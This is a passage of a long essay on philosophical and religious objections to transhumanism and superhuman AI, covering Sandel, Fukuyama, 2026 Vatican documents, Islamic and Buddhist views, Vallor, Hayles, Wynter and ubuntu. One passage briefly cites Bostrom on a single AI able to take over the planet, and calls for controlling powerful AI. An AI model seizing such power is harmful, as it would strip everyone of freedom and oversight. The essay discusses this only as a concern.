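In *The Case Against Perfection*, the American political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) looks for an objection that would still hold if enhancement were safe and available to everyone. He rejects several popular ones. He argues that enhancement would not make sport unfair in any new sense, because some athletes already have much better genes than others. He adds that if poor people could not afford the treatment, the government could pay for it.

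Sandel himself objects to the attitude behind enhancement. Fans admire the baseball player Joe DiMaggio for making the game look effortless, and nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player deserves Michael Jordan's contract for training harder than Jordan. Sandel infers that people admire natural talent partly because it is not the player's own doing. Parents learn a similar attitude by loving children they did not choose. The theologian William F. May calls it an "openness to the unbidden". Sandel thinks that people who try to choose every trait are trying to control what they used to receive, and that they risk losing the ability to see anything as a gift.

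Sandel expects this to make people less humble, more burdened with responsibility and less willing to share. His point about responsibility is the most concrete, and probably the best argument in the essay. Today a coach can blame a player who misses a rebound for standing in the wrong place, but if height were a choice, the coach could also blame the player for being too short. He reports that on some professional teams, players who didn't take stimulants already faced criticism for "playing naked". The argument needs no religious belief, and it explains how an optional enhancement can still change how people see those who decline it.

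Sandel's argument about sharing is weaker. He compares society to an insurance pool, which people join because they don't know who will fall ill. Successful people have a similar reason to share, because they know their talents were luck. If talents became a matter of choice, the successful might decide that they owed nobody anything. But a child whose parents bought a talent has done no more to earn it than a child who inherited one, and would have just as much reason to share, though they might not feel it.

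Sandel also doubts that free choice removes what was wrong with eugenics. In 1980 a philanthropist opened a sperm bank to breed clever babies from Nobel laureates. A commercial rival without that mission recruited tall donors with college degrees because customers wanted them. Sandel thinks anyone troubled by the first should be equally troubled by the second, since both turn children into products of design.

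He finds the wish for mastery stated openly in a 1969 article by the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who wrote that Copernicus and Darwin had demoted man and that the new biology would give him back his central role. Sinsheimer accepted that science had hurt human pride and saw genetic engineering as a way to restore it.

### Medicine refuses limits too

Sandel says that people can see life as a gift without believing in a giver. Commonweal notes that even firm secularists speak of a musician's gifts, and may mean only abilities beyond our control. But cancer is beyond our control too, so that alone doesn't make something a gift. Leon Kass, who chaired the council that produced *Beyond Therapy*, asked for respect for "the special gift that is our own given nature". Bostrom replies that we would still be picking lice off one another if our ancestors had shared Kass's attitude. He says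 that some of nature's gifts are poisoned, and that people are wise to refuse malaria and dementia.

Sandel answers that healing lets a person's natural capacities flourish, while enhancement overrides them. His own example shows that this distinction is hard to apply. Doctors first gave growth hormone to children whose bodies made too little of it. Parents of other short children then asked why the cause should matter, since classmates treated their children the same way. US regulators eventually approved the hormone for healthy children expected to be among the shortest one per cent of adults.

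The line between treatment and enhancement can be blurred and still separate clear cases, such as setting a broken leg and adding a third one. But medicine has moved many limits, including some that people once considered natural, such as going blind from cataracts in old age. Bioconservatives need to explain why the remaining limits deserve more respect than the ones doctors have removed. This is roughly the challenge of the reversal test, and saying that nature gave us the remaining limits does not meet it.

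Kass also predicts that people who mastered their own nature would become shallow and contented, like the citizens of *Brave New World*, the novel by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous. Bostrom rightly objects that transhumanists propose nearly the opposite of what happens in the novel, where the rulers deliberately make most citizens less intelligent and discourage them from thinking. The novel is a better warning about who controls the technology, and it also gives people a reason to ask what they would lose by always feeling content.

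### Equal rights and Factor X

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, worries most about what biotechnology could do to democracy. Liberal democracies give equal rights to people with very unequal abilities. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he says he thinks this makes sense only if all humans share some essential quality, which he calls "Factor X", that entitles them to a higher status than other animals. In his view, Factor X is the whole that reason, language, emotion and other such capacities form together in a human being. Biotechnology could change that whole, perhaps in some people and not in others. That would remove the basis for equal rights, and Fukuyama suggests that Nietzsche is a better guide to what would follow than most bioethicists.

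No part of this argument requires God. Fukuyama gets his idea of rights from a view of human nature that goes back to Aristotle.

Bostrom replies that "dignity" can mean either moral status, which is a right to basic respect, or a kind of excellence that people have in different degrees. He sees no reason why posthumans could not have both. He also does not think that one group must lose moral status for another to gain it. Western societies have extended it to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from anyone else.

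This history is encouraging, but reformers usually won those extensions by arguing that the people left out were the same kind of being as the people already included. Posthumans would have to respect beings much less capable than themselves. Humans have a mixed record at this, officially giving full rights to people with profound intellectual disabilities while keeping pigs in crates.

A deeper problem for Fukuyama's argument is that Factor X must be a quality that every human has today and that enhancement could take away, and it is hard to think of one. If it requires the full set of human capacities, newborn babies and some disabled people already lack it, so it is a poor basis for equal rights. If it requires only being human, an enhanced child of human parents would presumably have it too.

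This objection does not answer the practical worry. The lawyer George Annas and two colleagues feared that posthumans would see ordinary people as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might attack first. They wanted the law to treat inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. Bostrom thinks enhanced and unenhanced people would overlap too much to form two camps. He points out that the tallest 90 per cent of people could already gang up on the shortest tenth, and that laws and institutions help to prevent this. But he makes an exception for a being powerful enough to take over the planet by itself. Its makers, he says, would have to ensure that it was humane. In 2005 he thought the problem might arise in a few decades, and Christiano now thinks it could arise within three years.

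### Four ways of being finite

The Vatican took up these questions twice in 2026. In March it published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?") by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise its doctrinal office. The commission describes four ways people can respond to knowing that they are finite. They can treat finite life as all there is, escape into an imaginary infinity, or try to come to terms with their limits. The commission recommends the fourth response, which is to live with the tension between being finite and longing for the infinite, in the hope that fulfilment will come as a gift.

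It criticises transhumanism as presumption, "both naive and arrogant", because transhumanists trust too much in human powers and hope to make themselves immortal. It criticises posthumanism as escapism because posthumanists begin by devaluing the human. By posthumanism it means roughly critical posthumanism, including the view that no human form deserves to be preserved as such.

That oversimplifies a little. Someone who is healthy at 170 is still finite, so the charge of presumption fits those who promise immortality much better than it fits those who want more good years. The commission also treats the two movements as one and says that both promote a crusade for science, a description few literary scholars who call themselves posthumanists would accept.

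But the commission regards the desire to surpass oneself as part of human nature. It borrows a word for this from Dante, who coined *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human, for his ascent into heaven. The commission objects when the desire means replacing or suppressing the human. This standard allows a drug against dementia but rules out Sutton's succession. The commission gives less guidance on cases in between, such as doubling a healthy person's memory, where it asks for a balance between what is technically possible and what is "humanly sensible".

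Its third chapter offers an alternative to the transhumanist idea of the self as a project. The commission describes a person's identity as both a gift and a task. Nobody is born finished, so everyone has to work out who they are, but they start from a body and a family they did not choose. The commission compares this to sewing a tailor-made suit rather than wearing a ready-made uniform. It also thinks people discover who they are mainly by giving themselves to others, which they first learn to do as somebody's child, and it complains that transhumanists forget that human beings are born.

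The commission denies that God directly wills congenital disabilities, and admits that the subject needs much more thought. But it considers dependence and vulnerability part of every human life, and thinks a disability can be an inescapable part of who someone is and an opportunity for "good, wisdom and beauty". Some disabled people would agree, and others would rather have a treatment. Theologians should be at least as cautious about finding wisdom in someone else's disability as engineers should be about seeing it only as a defect.

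More surprisingly, the same chapter describes people as agents in the evolution of the universe, who can give nature new forms as long as they respect its laws and answer to God for what they do. Apart from the duty to answer to God, this is close to Julian Huxley's description of humanity as the managing director of evolution.

### A project to be optimised

Pope Leo XIV followed with an encyclical, a papal letter with much more authority than the commission's text. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to industrial labour.

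In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) accepts AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance. He objects to treating the person as "a project to be optimized", a phrase that many transhumanists would probably accept as a description of their own aims. He also warns against absolutising intelligence, which means making it the measure of everything else. This matters for anyone who feels small beside a superintelligence because, if Leo is right, Bostrom's scale from the mouse to far beyond Einstein ranks people by only one of their qualities. Atheists can agree with him about this, and people who go on loving a parent with dementia already value a person for more than intelligence.

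Leo also says that even speculative ideas about surpassing humanity change the collective imagination, and that when people see humanity as something to surpass, some lives come to seem less worthy. He seems to mean that if future beings set the standard, everyone alive now falls short of it, especially the very old, the sick and the disabled.

This does not follow logically, because Bostrom can say that wanting better abilities is compatible with equal moral status. Doctors have nearly wiped out polio without deciding that people who had it matter less. Leo's claim is more plausible as psychology. People do go from wishing that a condition did not exist to wishing that fewer people had it, and Huxley's support for sterilisation is an example. But whether today's ideas about the future have this effect is an empirical question. The commission makes a similar claim about the collective imagination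 and cites films and novels, which show that such ideas are popular but not how they affect the audience.

The religious account of worth has one clear advantage over Fukuyama's because it doesn't need any human trait to serve as Factor X. The commission says that people have infinite dignity because God wills and loves each of them. If so, nobody can lose their dignity by being slow or forgetful. Nonbelievers cannot use this argument, though they can reach a similar conclusion if they hold that people's worth doesn't depend on their abilities. The argument also doesn't obviously support keeping human limits, because a God who loves people regardless of their abilities would presumably love enhanced people too.

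Leo's final answer to transhumanism is that the true way to become "more than human" is grace, which Catholics understand as God's free gift of a share in his own life. For a believer, this explains why people long for more than they have and why no machine could satisfy them. But the answer depends entirely on faith, so it has nothing to offer someone who doesn't believe in God. Even for believers, it doesn't rule out every transhumanist aim, since a Catholic could hope for eternal life and also take a pill that added thirty years to this one.

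### An Islamic critique of Kurzweil

The philosopher Muhammad Faruque has a different objection. He thinks transhumanists are mistaken about what a self is. Faruque (2026), in *Immortality through AI?*, praises Kurzweil's concern for health and knowledge but rejects Kurzweil's belief that a person is a pattern of information, which would mean people could survive by making regular backups.

Faruque explains that Islamic philosophers understood consciousness as presence, meaning that people are aware of themselves directly, before they form any idea or picture of themselves. Suhrawardi, a twelfth-century Persian philosopher, argued that a woman could not know herself only through a mental image. She would have to recognise it as an image of herself, which she could do only if she already knew herself in some other way. On this view, storing every image she has of herself would not give a computer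 her consciousness.

Suhrawardi's argument does not rely on the Qur'an, so people of any religion or none could find it convincing. But it supports less than Faruque wants, because it suggests only that self-awareness is not a mental picture of oneself. That leaves open whether a machine could have it. Faruque adds that future computers will work as today's do, moving electric charge around without awareness, only faster. However, brains are conscious even though a single neuron presumably is not.

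Other parts of Faruque's critique are more religious. He describes the self as standing between body and spirit, with a God-given disposition called *fiṭrah* that is open to the divine. He thinks this self can grow without limit, so he is not defending human limits as Kass does. But he thinks growth comes from ethical and spiritual effort, in harmony with society and nature. Kurzweil, by contrast, treats enhancement as a personal choice and expects that people will be able to call up spiritual experiences whenever they like. Faruque also notes that Islamic law gives legal personhood even to humans who cannot reason, because they are human, which is much the same result that Leo and Fukuyama want.

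### A Buddhist response

Buddhism traditionally attributes suffering to craving, including the craving to go on existing. On this view, the wish to live for a thousand years is part of what causes suffering, and fulfilling it would not end that suffering. Buddhists cannot object that transhumanists are tampering with a God-given nature, because Buddhism has no creator God and denies that there is a permanent self.

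Buddhist tradition has beings that resemble posthumans. The devas, or gods, live in great pleasure for immense periods, but eventually they die and are reborn like everyone else. In one early discourse, a god named Baka believes that his world will last for ever, and the Buddha visits to tell him he is wrong. Buddhists have traditionally considered it luckier to be born human than to be born a god, because the gods are too comfortable to look for a way out of suffering, while humans suffer enough to start looking but not so much that they can't continue.

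People can accept much of this without believing in rebirth. Someone who is terrified of dying at 80 may be just as terrified at 800, with more to lose. But this is an argument against relying on a longer life for peace of mind, not against living longer. Buddhists take medicine, and a longer life would give them more time to meditate.

Some Buddhists are open to technology. In 2005 the Dalai Lama told a meeting of neuroscientists that if an electrode could safely free people from negative emotions without harming their intelligence or critical thinking, he would be the first patient. James Hughes, a Buddhist sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, hopes that such technologies will help people become more virtuous. David Pearce, whom Faruque quotes, goes further and predicts that biotechnology will abolish suffering. A traditional Buddhist might share Pearce's goal but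 doubt his method, because Buddhism teaches that the devas, or gods, live in bliss and are still not liberated from rebirth.

### Believers who want to go beyond the human

Some religious people think God will fulfil his promises partly through technology. Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Orthodox librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow, taught that Christians had a duty to use science to raise the dead. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, believed that evolution was drawing minds together towards a final unity with God, which he called the Omega Point. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, draw on their church's teaching that people can become like God, and see science as one of the means God has provided.

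They have a good answer to the charge of presumption. Christians often thank God for a recovery that surgeons brought about, and see no contradiction in it. If God can heal people through a surgeon, he could presumably also take them past their present limits through an engineer. The commission partly agrees, since it approves of Pope Benedict XVI's view that technological progress answers a calling from God.

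The commission rejects the claim that technology could make people divine, because it believes that sharing in God's life means a loving relationship with him, which no technique can produce. This seems right on the commission's own terms. Someone with a perfect memory and a thousand years to live could still be vain, unkind and uninterested in God. But if enhancement cannot do what grace does, it need not compete with grace either, and believers have to judge each proposal by how it would affect people. A Catholic who accepted both Leo's view of grace and Habermas's argument could take the drug for a longer life but refuse to design a child.

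## The objection that these ideas start from a false picture of the human being

Most religious and conservative critics deny that being outdone by machines would make people worth less. Other critics think that those who expect machines to surpass humans start from a mistaken description of human beings, one that makes them seem easy to outdo.

These critics disagree about what should replace the false picture. Humanists want to restore a fuller picture of people as creatures who feel, judge and care for one another. Critical posthumanists reply that humanists created the false picture.

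### What the word "superhuman" leaves out

At a machine learning conference in September 2023, Yoshua Bengio warned about "superhuman" AI. The philosopher Shannon Vallor asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She writes in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that Bengio calls a system superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". He saw no reason why a silicon machine could not perform any computation the brain performs.

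Vallor thinks people lose the comparison with machines as soon as they accept that being human consists of performing tasks. A machine that performs more tasks, and performs them better, is then more than human by definition, and engineers only have to build it. Colossus, a British wartime computer, helped to break codes faster than people could, and nobody thinks it was more than human. A machine that outperforms people at many more tasks would be more than human only if human beings are just versatile machines for completing tasks.

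She adds that the list has become commercial. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nursing one's dying mother at home does not obviously count as work under this definition, but doing the same for a stranger would count if an agency paid for it. *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* describes a similar narrowing in games, where developers treat "play" as making permissible moves in search of victory, which leaves out most of the reasons people play cards with their grandparents. Jones (2026) made the same point about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in a Gresham College lecture, since his artistry comes from decades of physical practice and feeling as well as from getting the notes right.

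Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, thinks Vallor is attacking a straw man, and asks what the brain could be doing other than computing. Perhaps the brain only computes, but that description could be true and still leave out what matters. Describing a wedding as a sequence of movements and sounds, for example, is accurate but leaves out that two people got married.

A better defence of Bengio is that he doesn't need to believe people are only task machines. Calling a crane's strength superhuman doesn't demean people. The gorilla problem can arise if machines simply outperform people at the tasks that bring power, and Vallor agrees with Bengio that powerful, unreliable AI systems urgently need better control. She also doesn't have to deny that intelligence can be ranked, though *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* supports her view that no single scale captures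 it. Her argument is about how people understand themselves. Someone who hears that AI is superhuman may conclude that it is a better kind of being, when the evidence shows only that it performs tasks better.

### Ashamed of having been born

In 1942, Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, visited an exhibition of new machines in California with a friend he calls T. T. fell silent, lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders took him to be ashamed of his clumsy body beside objects that worked so perfectly, and ultimately of having been born rather than manufactured. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he called this "Promethean shame", the shame people feel at the humiliatingly high quality of the things they have made.

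Anders answered the objection that people would feel proud of their machines by pointing out that hardly any visitors to such an exhibition had made anything in it, so most had nothing to be proud of. His reading of T. is harder to defend, because T. hid his hands but never mentioned shame, and one man's behavior is weak evidence about a whole era. But Anders does describe how a person could adopt a machine's standard as their own, as the bookkeeper did with the phone.

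Anders also noticed that people might next re-engineer themselves to suit their machines. He saw this as a kind of surrender, where Huxley would have seen ambition. Anders's criticism seems unfair to someone who wants thirty more healthy years, because that person isn't trying to match a machine. It better fits someone who wants perfect recall because a phone has it.

### Calculation and judgment

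Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT whose family had also left Nazi Germany, worried more about what people would hand over to computers than about shame. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists began to discuss automated therapy.

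Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates calculation from judgment. Both people and machines can calculate, which means reaching a result by following rules, but judging means choosing in the light of values that people come to hold by living a human life. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and his own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He argued that people ought not to give some decisions to computers, even if computers turn out to be able to make them.

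Weizenbaum's position has aged well because it did not depend on machines staying weak. He saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but thought its intelligence would always be alien to human problems and concerns. A judge who has children can imagine how a woman he sends to prison will miss hers. Still, the woman might prefer a machine that gives everyone the same sentence for the same crime to a tired judge who dislikes her accent. Weizenbaum would have to tell her that having a human decide is worth some unfairness, and I doubt that every defendant would agree.

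### When the mirror proves a theorem

In her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, Vallor compares AI models to mirrors. The training data is the light, the trained model is the polished glass, and the answers are reflections of things people have already written. She argues that a reflected mind does not think, just as a reflected flame does not burn. She infers that models can mirror only the shapes of thoughts people have already had. When she asked one for styles of art that nobody had invented yet, it offered multi-sensory art. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers the contrast between prediction from the past and moral imagination the most original claim in her book.

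In its strong form, the claim has not lasted. In September 2026, some 10,000 OpenAI agents proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. The proof was not in any model's training data, and a system that produces a new theorem is not much like a mirror. A defender of Vallor could call the work a rearrangement of old thoughts, because the agents built on methods that mathematicians had already published, but a good deal of human mathematics is also a rearrangement of old thoughts.

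Vallor also doubts that AI can enter what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, where people justify their claims to one another. She says that a model asked how it reached an answer produces a plausible but invented account. Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, replies that ELIZA already gave people the experience of being heard and understood, and asks what more anyone could require. People could surely require a great deal more, since ELIZA understood nothing, which is why its users' reactions alarmed Weizenbaum. Hudson argues more convincingly that Sellars required only that speakers be able to justify what they say, which language models can often do. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people, too, sometimes invent the reasons they give for their own behaviour.

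Vallor puts most weight on experience and care, so her case doesn't get weaker with every new model, as it would if it rested on a list of things machines can't do. She says that an AI tool "is dark inside". She also told Nautilus that Geoffrey Hinton was "so far out over his skis" in talking about machines' knowledge and experience, because brains and models resemble each other only superficially. She may well be right, but nobody knows how to check whether a machine has experiences.

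Her argument doesn't depend on machines lacking conscious experience, however. If a machine could one day grieve, a woman's grief for her brother would be no shallower, just as parents don't love their first child less when they have a second. People would lose a claim to be unique and would probably owe the machine some consideration, but they would have as much reason to value their own lives as before. Those who base human worth on qualities that nothing else has will have to fear any discovery that machines, or animals such as octopuses, share them.

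### Subhuman superintelligence

In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Gamburd responded to the Navier–Stokes proof by giving such systems a harsher name, "subhuman superintelligence". He starts from a remark that the art historian Erwin Panofsky made in 1938 about the Latin word *humanitas*. Panofsky said that the word means a value when people contrast humanity with what is less than human, and a limitation when they contrast it with what is more than human. Gamburd thinks AI is both more and less than human. It calculates faster than any person, so people look limited beside it, but it has none of the *humanitas* that Panofsky valued.

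Panofsky's distinction explains why people misunderstand each other when they discuss superhuman AI. Bengio uses "human" to mean a limit that machines can exceed, while Vallor uses it to mean something worth being.

Gamburd then argues that an authority without *humanitas* can dictate but cannot judge. People can ask a judge for reasons, whereas a dictate comes without any. He sees the same lack in a computer-checked certificate, which makes a theorem certain without showing why it is true. But OpenAI's proof also includes a 166-page text, which Gamburd accepts people can presumably read. Nobody had finished reading it when he wrote, but that doesn't mean it lacks reasons. His objection applies better to the proofs he expects next, which may be too long and strange for anyone to follow in a lifetime.

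"Subhuman" is also an uncomfortable word, since the Nazis were using it about Jews like Panofsky when he wrote. Panofsky's example of someone without *humanitas* was the barbarian or "vulgarian", who belongs to the human species but lacks moral respect, learning and urbanity. He meant to defend civilisation against brutes, but critical posthumanists dislike humanism for setting a standard of humanity that some humans fail.

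### Who counted as human

In an open letter written after the 1992 Los Angeles riots, the Jamaican novelist and theorist Sylvia Wynter drew attention to reports that officials in the city's justice system used the letters N.H.I., for "no humans involved", in cases concerning young, jobless Black men. The officials presumably knew that the men were biologically human, but Wynter thinks they had learned to mistake one kind of person for humanity as a whole.

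Wynter calls this figure "Man" and traces his history in a 2003 essay. In the Renaissance he was the rational citizen, and Europeans classed the peoples they conquered as irrational. By the nineteenth century he had become the winner of a Darwinian and economic struggle, which made the poor and the colonised look like evolution's failures. Wynter holds that people live by stories about what a human is as well as by biology, so they could come to live by better ones. This resembles the loop Hacking describes, in which ways of classifying people change the people classified.

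A reader of Wynter might question why Bostrom's scale of intelligence puts the "village idiot" at the bottom of the human range. Farman similarly complains that transhumanists imagine the future of intelligence in terms of one civilisation's forms of life and thought. This complaint does not fit every transhumanist, since he also mentions a transgender version of transhumanism and a proposal for a Black transhuman liberation theology. A danger can also be real even if the ideas used to describe it have a biased history. If machines took control of the world, the people whom "Man" had left out would lose their freedom along with everyone else.

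Rosi Braidotti, an Italian-Australian philosopher, uses Leonardo's drawing of the Vitruvian Man as the emblem of humanism. The figure's perfect proportions make him the measure of all things, and he is white, male and able-bodied. In *The Posthuman* (2013) she replaces him with a subject made up of relations to other people, animals, machines and the earth. She likes new technology but does not want to use it to escape the body.

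The American theorist Donna Haraway had tried something similar with the cyborg. Two scientists coined the word in 1960 for a human altered to live in space. In her "Cyborg Manifesto" of 1985, Haraway used it for anyone whose life already mixes organism and machine, which she thought included everybody. She was arguing partly against feminists who appealed to women's closeness to nature. A cyborg has no original purity to go back to, so it can't base its politics on one. Haraway later kept her distance from the word "posthuman" because other writers had attached it to dreams of enhancement. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, is similarly irritated by popular uses of "posthuman", which he thinks describe transhumanism.

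### How information lost its body

In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), N. Katherine Hayles explains how so many people came to think of a mind as something that could leave its body. She goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1948 measured the information in a message by how improbable it was. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, whatever the toss decides.

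Shannon left out meaning on purpose, because a telephone engineer has to transmit any message, whatever it is about. At a series of conferences on cybernetics after the war, the British physicist Donald MacKay proposed measuring information by the change a message makes in the person who receives it. That would have kept information tied to a particular person, but the change was much harder to measure, and researchers adopted Shannon's definition. Hayles argues that later writers forgot that leaving out meaning was a convenience. They began to treat the pattern as the essential part of a person and the body as its packaging, until Moravec could imagine a robot surgeon reading a brain layer by layer and starting up the mind in a computer.

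Hayles reads Alan Turing's test in the same way. In his 1950 paper, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing then asks what would happen if a machine took one of their places. He kept the players out of sight so as not to penalise the machine for its inability to "shine in beauty competitions". Hayles thinks this arrangement settles the important question before anyone types a word, because it tests only the kind of thinking that can be conveyed in typed messages.

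This is very like Vallor's argument about "superhuman". Hayles argues that an interrogator who depends on a terminal to find out who is in the next room is already part of a system that includes the terminal, and concludes that the self-contained human was a fiction. Vallor, by contrast, wants to protect people from confusing themselves with their tools.

Turing could answer that hiding a body doesn't deny that it matters. Orchestras have held auditions behind a screen without implying that a violinist's body is irrelevant to the playing. And even if information always needs some body, it doesn't follow that a mind needs one made of flesh. According to the National Humanities Center's *Contemplating Singularity* (2009), Hayles called human consciousness essentially analog and pointed out that even digital computing sits between analog inputs and outputs. But engineers routinely record violins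 digitally, and few listeners can hear what is missing, though this doesn't settle whether a digital mind would lack anything.

Some praise of humans also seems to leave out the body. The columnist Thomas Friedman wrote in October 2026 that people had become "godlike as a species", partly by freeing intelligence from biology. In *The Divine Human*, the science writer Sonia Shah (2026) replied that the body helps make a brain intelligent. A person crossing a road takes in the smell of rain and the sound of a car while coordinating hundreds of muscles. Shah objects equally to ranking humans above other animals, which can do much the same.

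### Already posthuman

Gardels (2026), in *We Are Already Post-Human*, updates Hayles's view. People need the bacteria in their guts, and in rich countries they also need computers to move food, fly aeroplanes and run stock markets. Hayles calls these mixtures of human and non-human decision-makers "cognitive assemblages". Gardels thinks they put humanity part of the way to the singularity, which he defines as the full fusion of humans and intelligent machines. He quotes Kevin Kelly, who says we are already in it and will recognise the change only in hindsight.

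People do depend on the bacteria in their bodies, but a popular figure used to illustrate this is wrong. In Right Click Save's *When We Became Posthuman*, Hayles says that non-human cells in the body outnumber human ones by about ten to one. In 2016, three biologists redid the count and estimated that the numbers of bacteria and human cells are roughly equal. The correction hardly affects the argument, since people would need their bacteria at any ratio.

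It is less clear that depending on technology means merging with it. Londoners have relied on their sewers since the 1860s and would soon fall ill without them, but the sewers are not part of them. Computers differ from sewers because they take part in decisions, and Hayles is right that analysing a stock market as if only people acted in it would be a mistake. Even so, a trader can be ruined in a way that a trading program, as far as anyone knows, cannot. Gardels's singularity is also so gradual that it has little in common with Vinge's, which was meant to be a point beyond which people could not foresee what would happen. Someone could accept everything Hayles says about assemblages and still fear the singularity Vinge described.

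### A person through other people

Hayles, Braidotti and Haraway all argue against a European picture of the person, which many people never held. A Zulu saying, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, means roughly that a person is a person through other people. Philosophers call the outlook behind it *ubuntu*, which means humanity or humaneness.

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti made a strong version of this objection in 1984. He argued that in traditional African thought human beings become persons gradually, by taking on obligations in a community. Infants have barely begun this process, elders may be far along, and some people fail at it. On this account cleverness does not make someone a person, so a machine that surpassed people at every test would not be more of a person as a result. Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist who has written about ubuntu and AI, argues that the trouble began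 when people made rationality the mark of personhood, because they then built machines modelled on it and used them to sort and rank human beings.

Ubuntu gives people an unusually good reason not to feel diminished by a capable machine, but it is less helpful when the machine takes part in community life. If relationships make persons, an AI that remembered birthdays, kept promises and sat up with the sick might have a claim to be a person, even if it felt nothing. A defender could require that the care be real, but would then have to answer Vallor's question about what is inside the machine. Menkiti's version also treats personhood as a matter of degree, which seems to rank babies and hermits low, much as Panofsky's standard ranked vulgarians low. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected that people are already persons, with some rights of their own, before the community shapes them.

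In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), the Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui argues that each culture has joined its techniques to its own view of the cosmos and of morality. He discusses a story from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist text, about a cook whose knife has stayed sharp for nineteen years because he follows the natural gaps in the ox. The cook says he cares about the Way, which goes beyond skill, so a machine that cut faster would not surpass him in what he values. Hui concludes that humanity has no single line of technical progress, and so no single endpoint that it must reach. But Chinese and American companies now build much the same language models, which suggests that different cultures can still follow the same technical path.

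### Rights without a sharp boundary

Religious critics fear that blurring the line between human and nonhuman will weaken human rights, and the Vatican's theologians accuse posthumanists of devaluing the human. In Commonweal, the philosopher Nolen Gertz accused both antihumanists and transhumanists of eroding social responsibility.

Wynter's history supplies one reply, since officials who wanted to deny people their rights often did so by defining the human to exclude them. But the people excluded usually wanted others to apply the category honestly rather than abandon it. British abolitionists in the 1780s put the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" on a medallion, and striking sanitation workers in Memphis in 1968 carried signs that read "I AM A MAN". Wynter is closer to them than her talk of overthrowing "Man" suggests, because she wants an account of the human that includes everyone.

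Rights may also depend less on theories of the human than either side assumes. In 1947 UNESCO, then led by Julian Huxley, asked thinkers from many traditions about the basis of human rights. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that they could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. The 1948 Universal Declaration calls human beings "endowed with reason and conscience", but courts protect newborn babies without testing for either. A law can give rights to every human being even if biologists find no sharp boundary around humanity, much as it can set the voting age at 18 without assuming that people change overnight.

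Gertz's worry about responsibility is harder to answer. If a bank, a credit agency and three computer models together refuse someone a loan, it is accurate to say that an assemblage decided, but saying so could also help the bank avoid blame. Vallor warns that those in power can use opaque AI systems to escape accountability. Hayles's description does not excuse anyone, though. Many people and machines may contribute to a decision while the law still holds the bank liable for it, as it holds a farmer liable for damage done by a bull. But lawmakers have to choose to assign that liability, and they may neglect to do so if they have got used to saying that agency is everywhere.

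South Africa has tested whether rights can rest on a different picture of the person. In 1995 its new Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty when it ruled on the case of two men convicted of four murders. The judges relied on the rights to life and dignity, and several also appealed to ubuntu, which the interim constitution mentioned. By Menkiti's standard the two men had failed badly at becoming persons. The judges thought the men were still owed the respect due to human beings, and that the rest of the community would damage its own humanity by killing them.

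## The objection that these ideas serve faith, money and power

Vallor, Hayles and Wynter argue about whether the usual picture of human beings is accurate. Other critics focus more on why people find ideas such as the singularity attractive, and on who gains when they spread. Some think these ideas satisfy a religious longing. Others think the ideas help a few companies gather money and power, and persuade everyone else that they have no say.

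### Heaven, new bodies and a date

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineers have been working on a religious project for about a thousand years. Early Christians mostly thought the practical arts had nothing to do with salvation. But in the Middle Ages some monks and scholars began to see these arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost, and Noble traces this hope through to space flight, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence.

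In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) draws a closer comparison, between early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic movements and the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Members of those movements felt alienated in the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci finds all three features in the books. Moravec and Kurzweil think people's bodies hold them back, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Their new world is cyberspace, and the new body is a machine or a simulation.

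*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) adds resurrection to the list, since both writers think future computers could simulate dead people closely enough to bring them back. Both also treat the outcome as inevitable, with evolution in place of God's plan. Kurzweil is open about some of this and has called the work a "spiritual quest".

Critics sometimes also draw a parallel with the elect, the few whom God has chosen to save, but it is a loose one. Kurzweil has urged readers to look after their health so that they live long enough to benefit, and people who pay to have their bodies frozen have in a sense reserved a place. But anyone with the money can join, and Kurzweil expects the technology to become cheap. There is also no last judgement like the one in the Book of Revelation, where the wicked suffer, because cruel people could upload their minds as easily as kind people.

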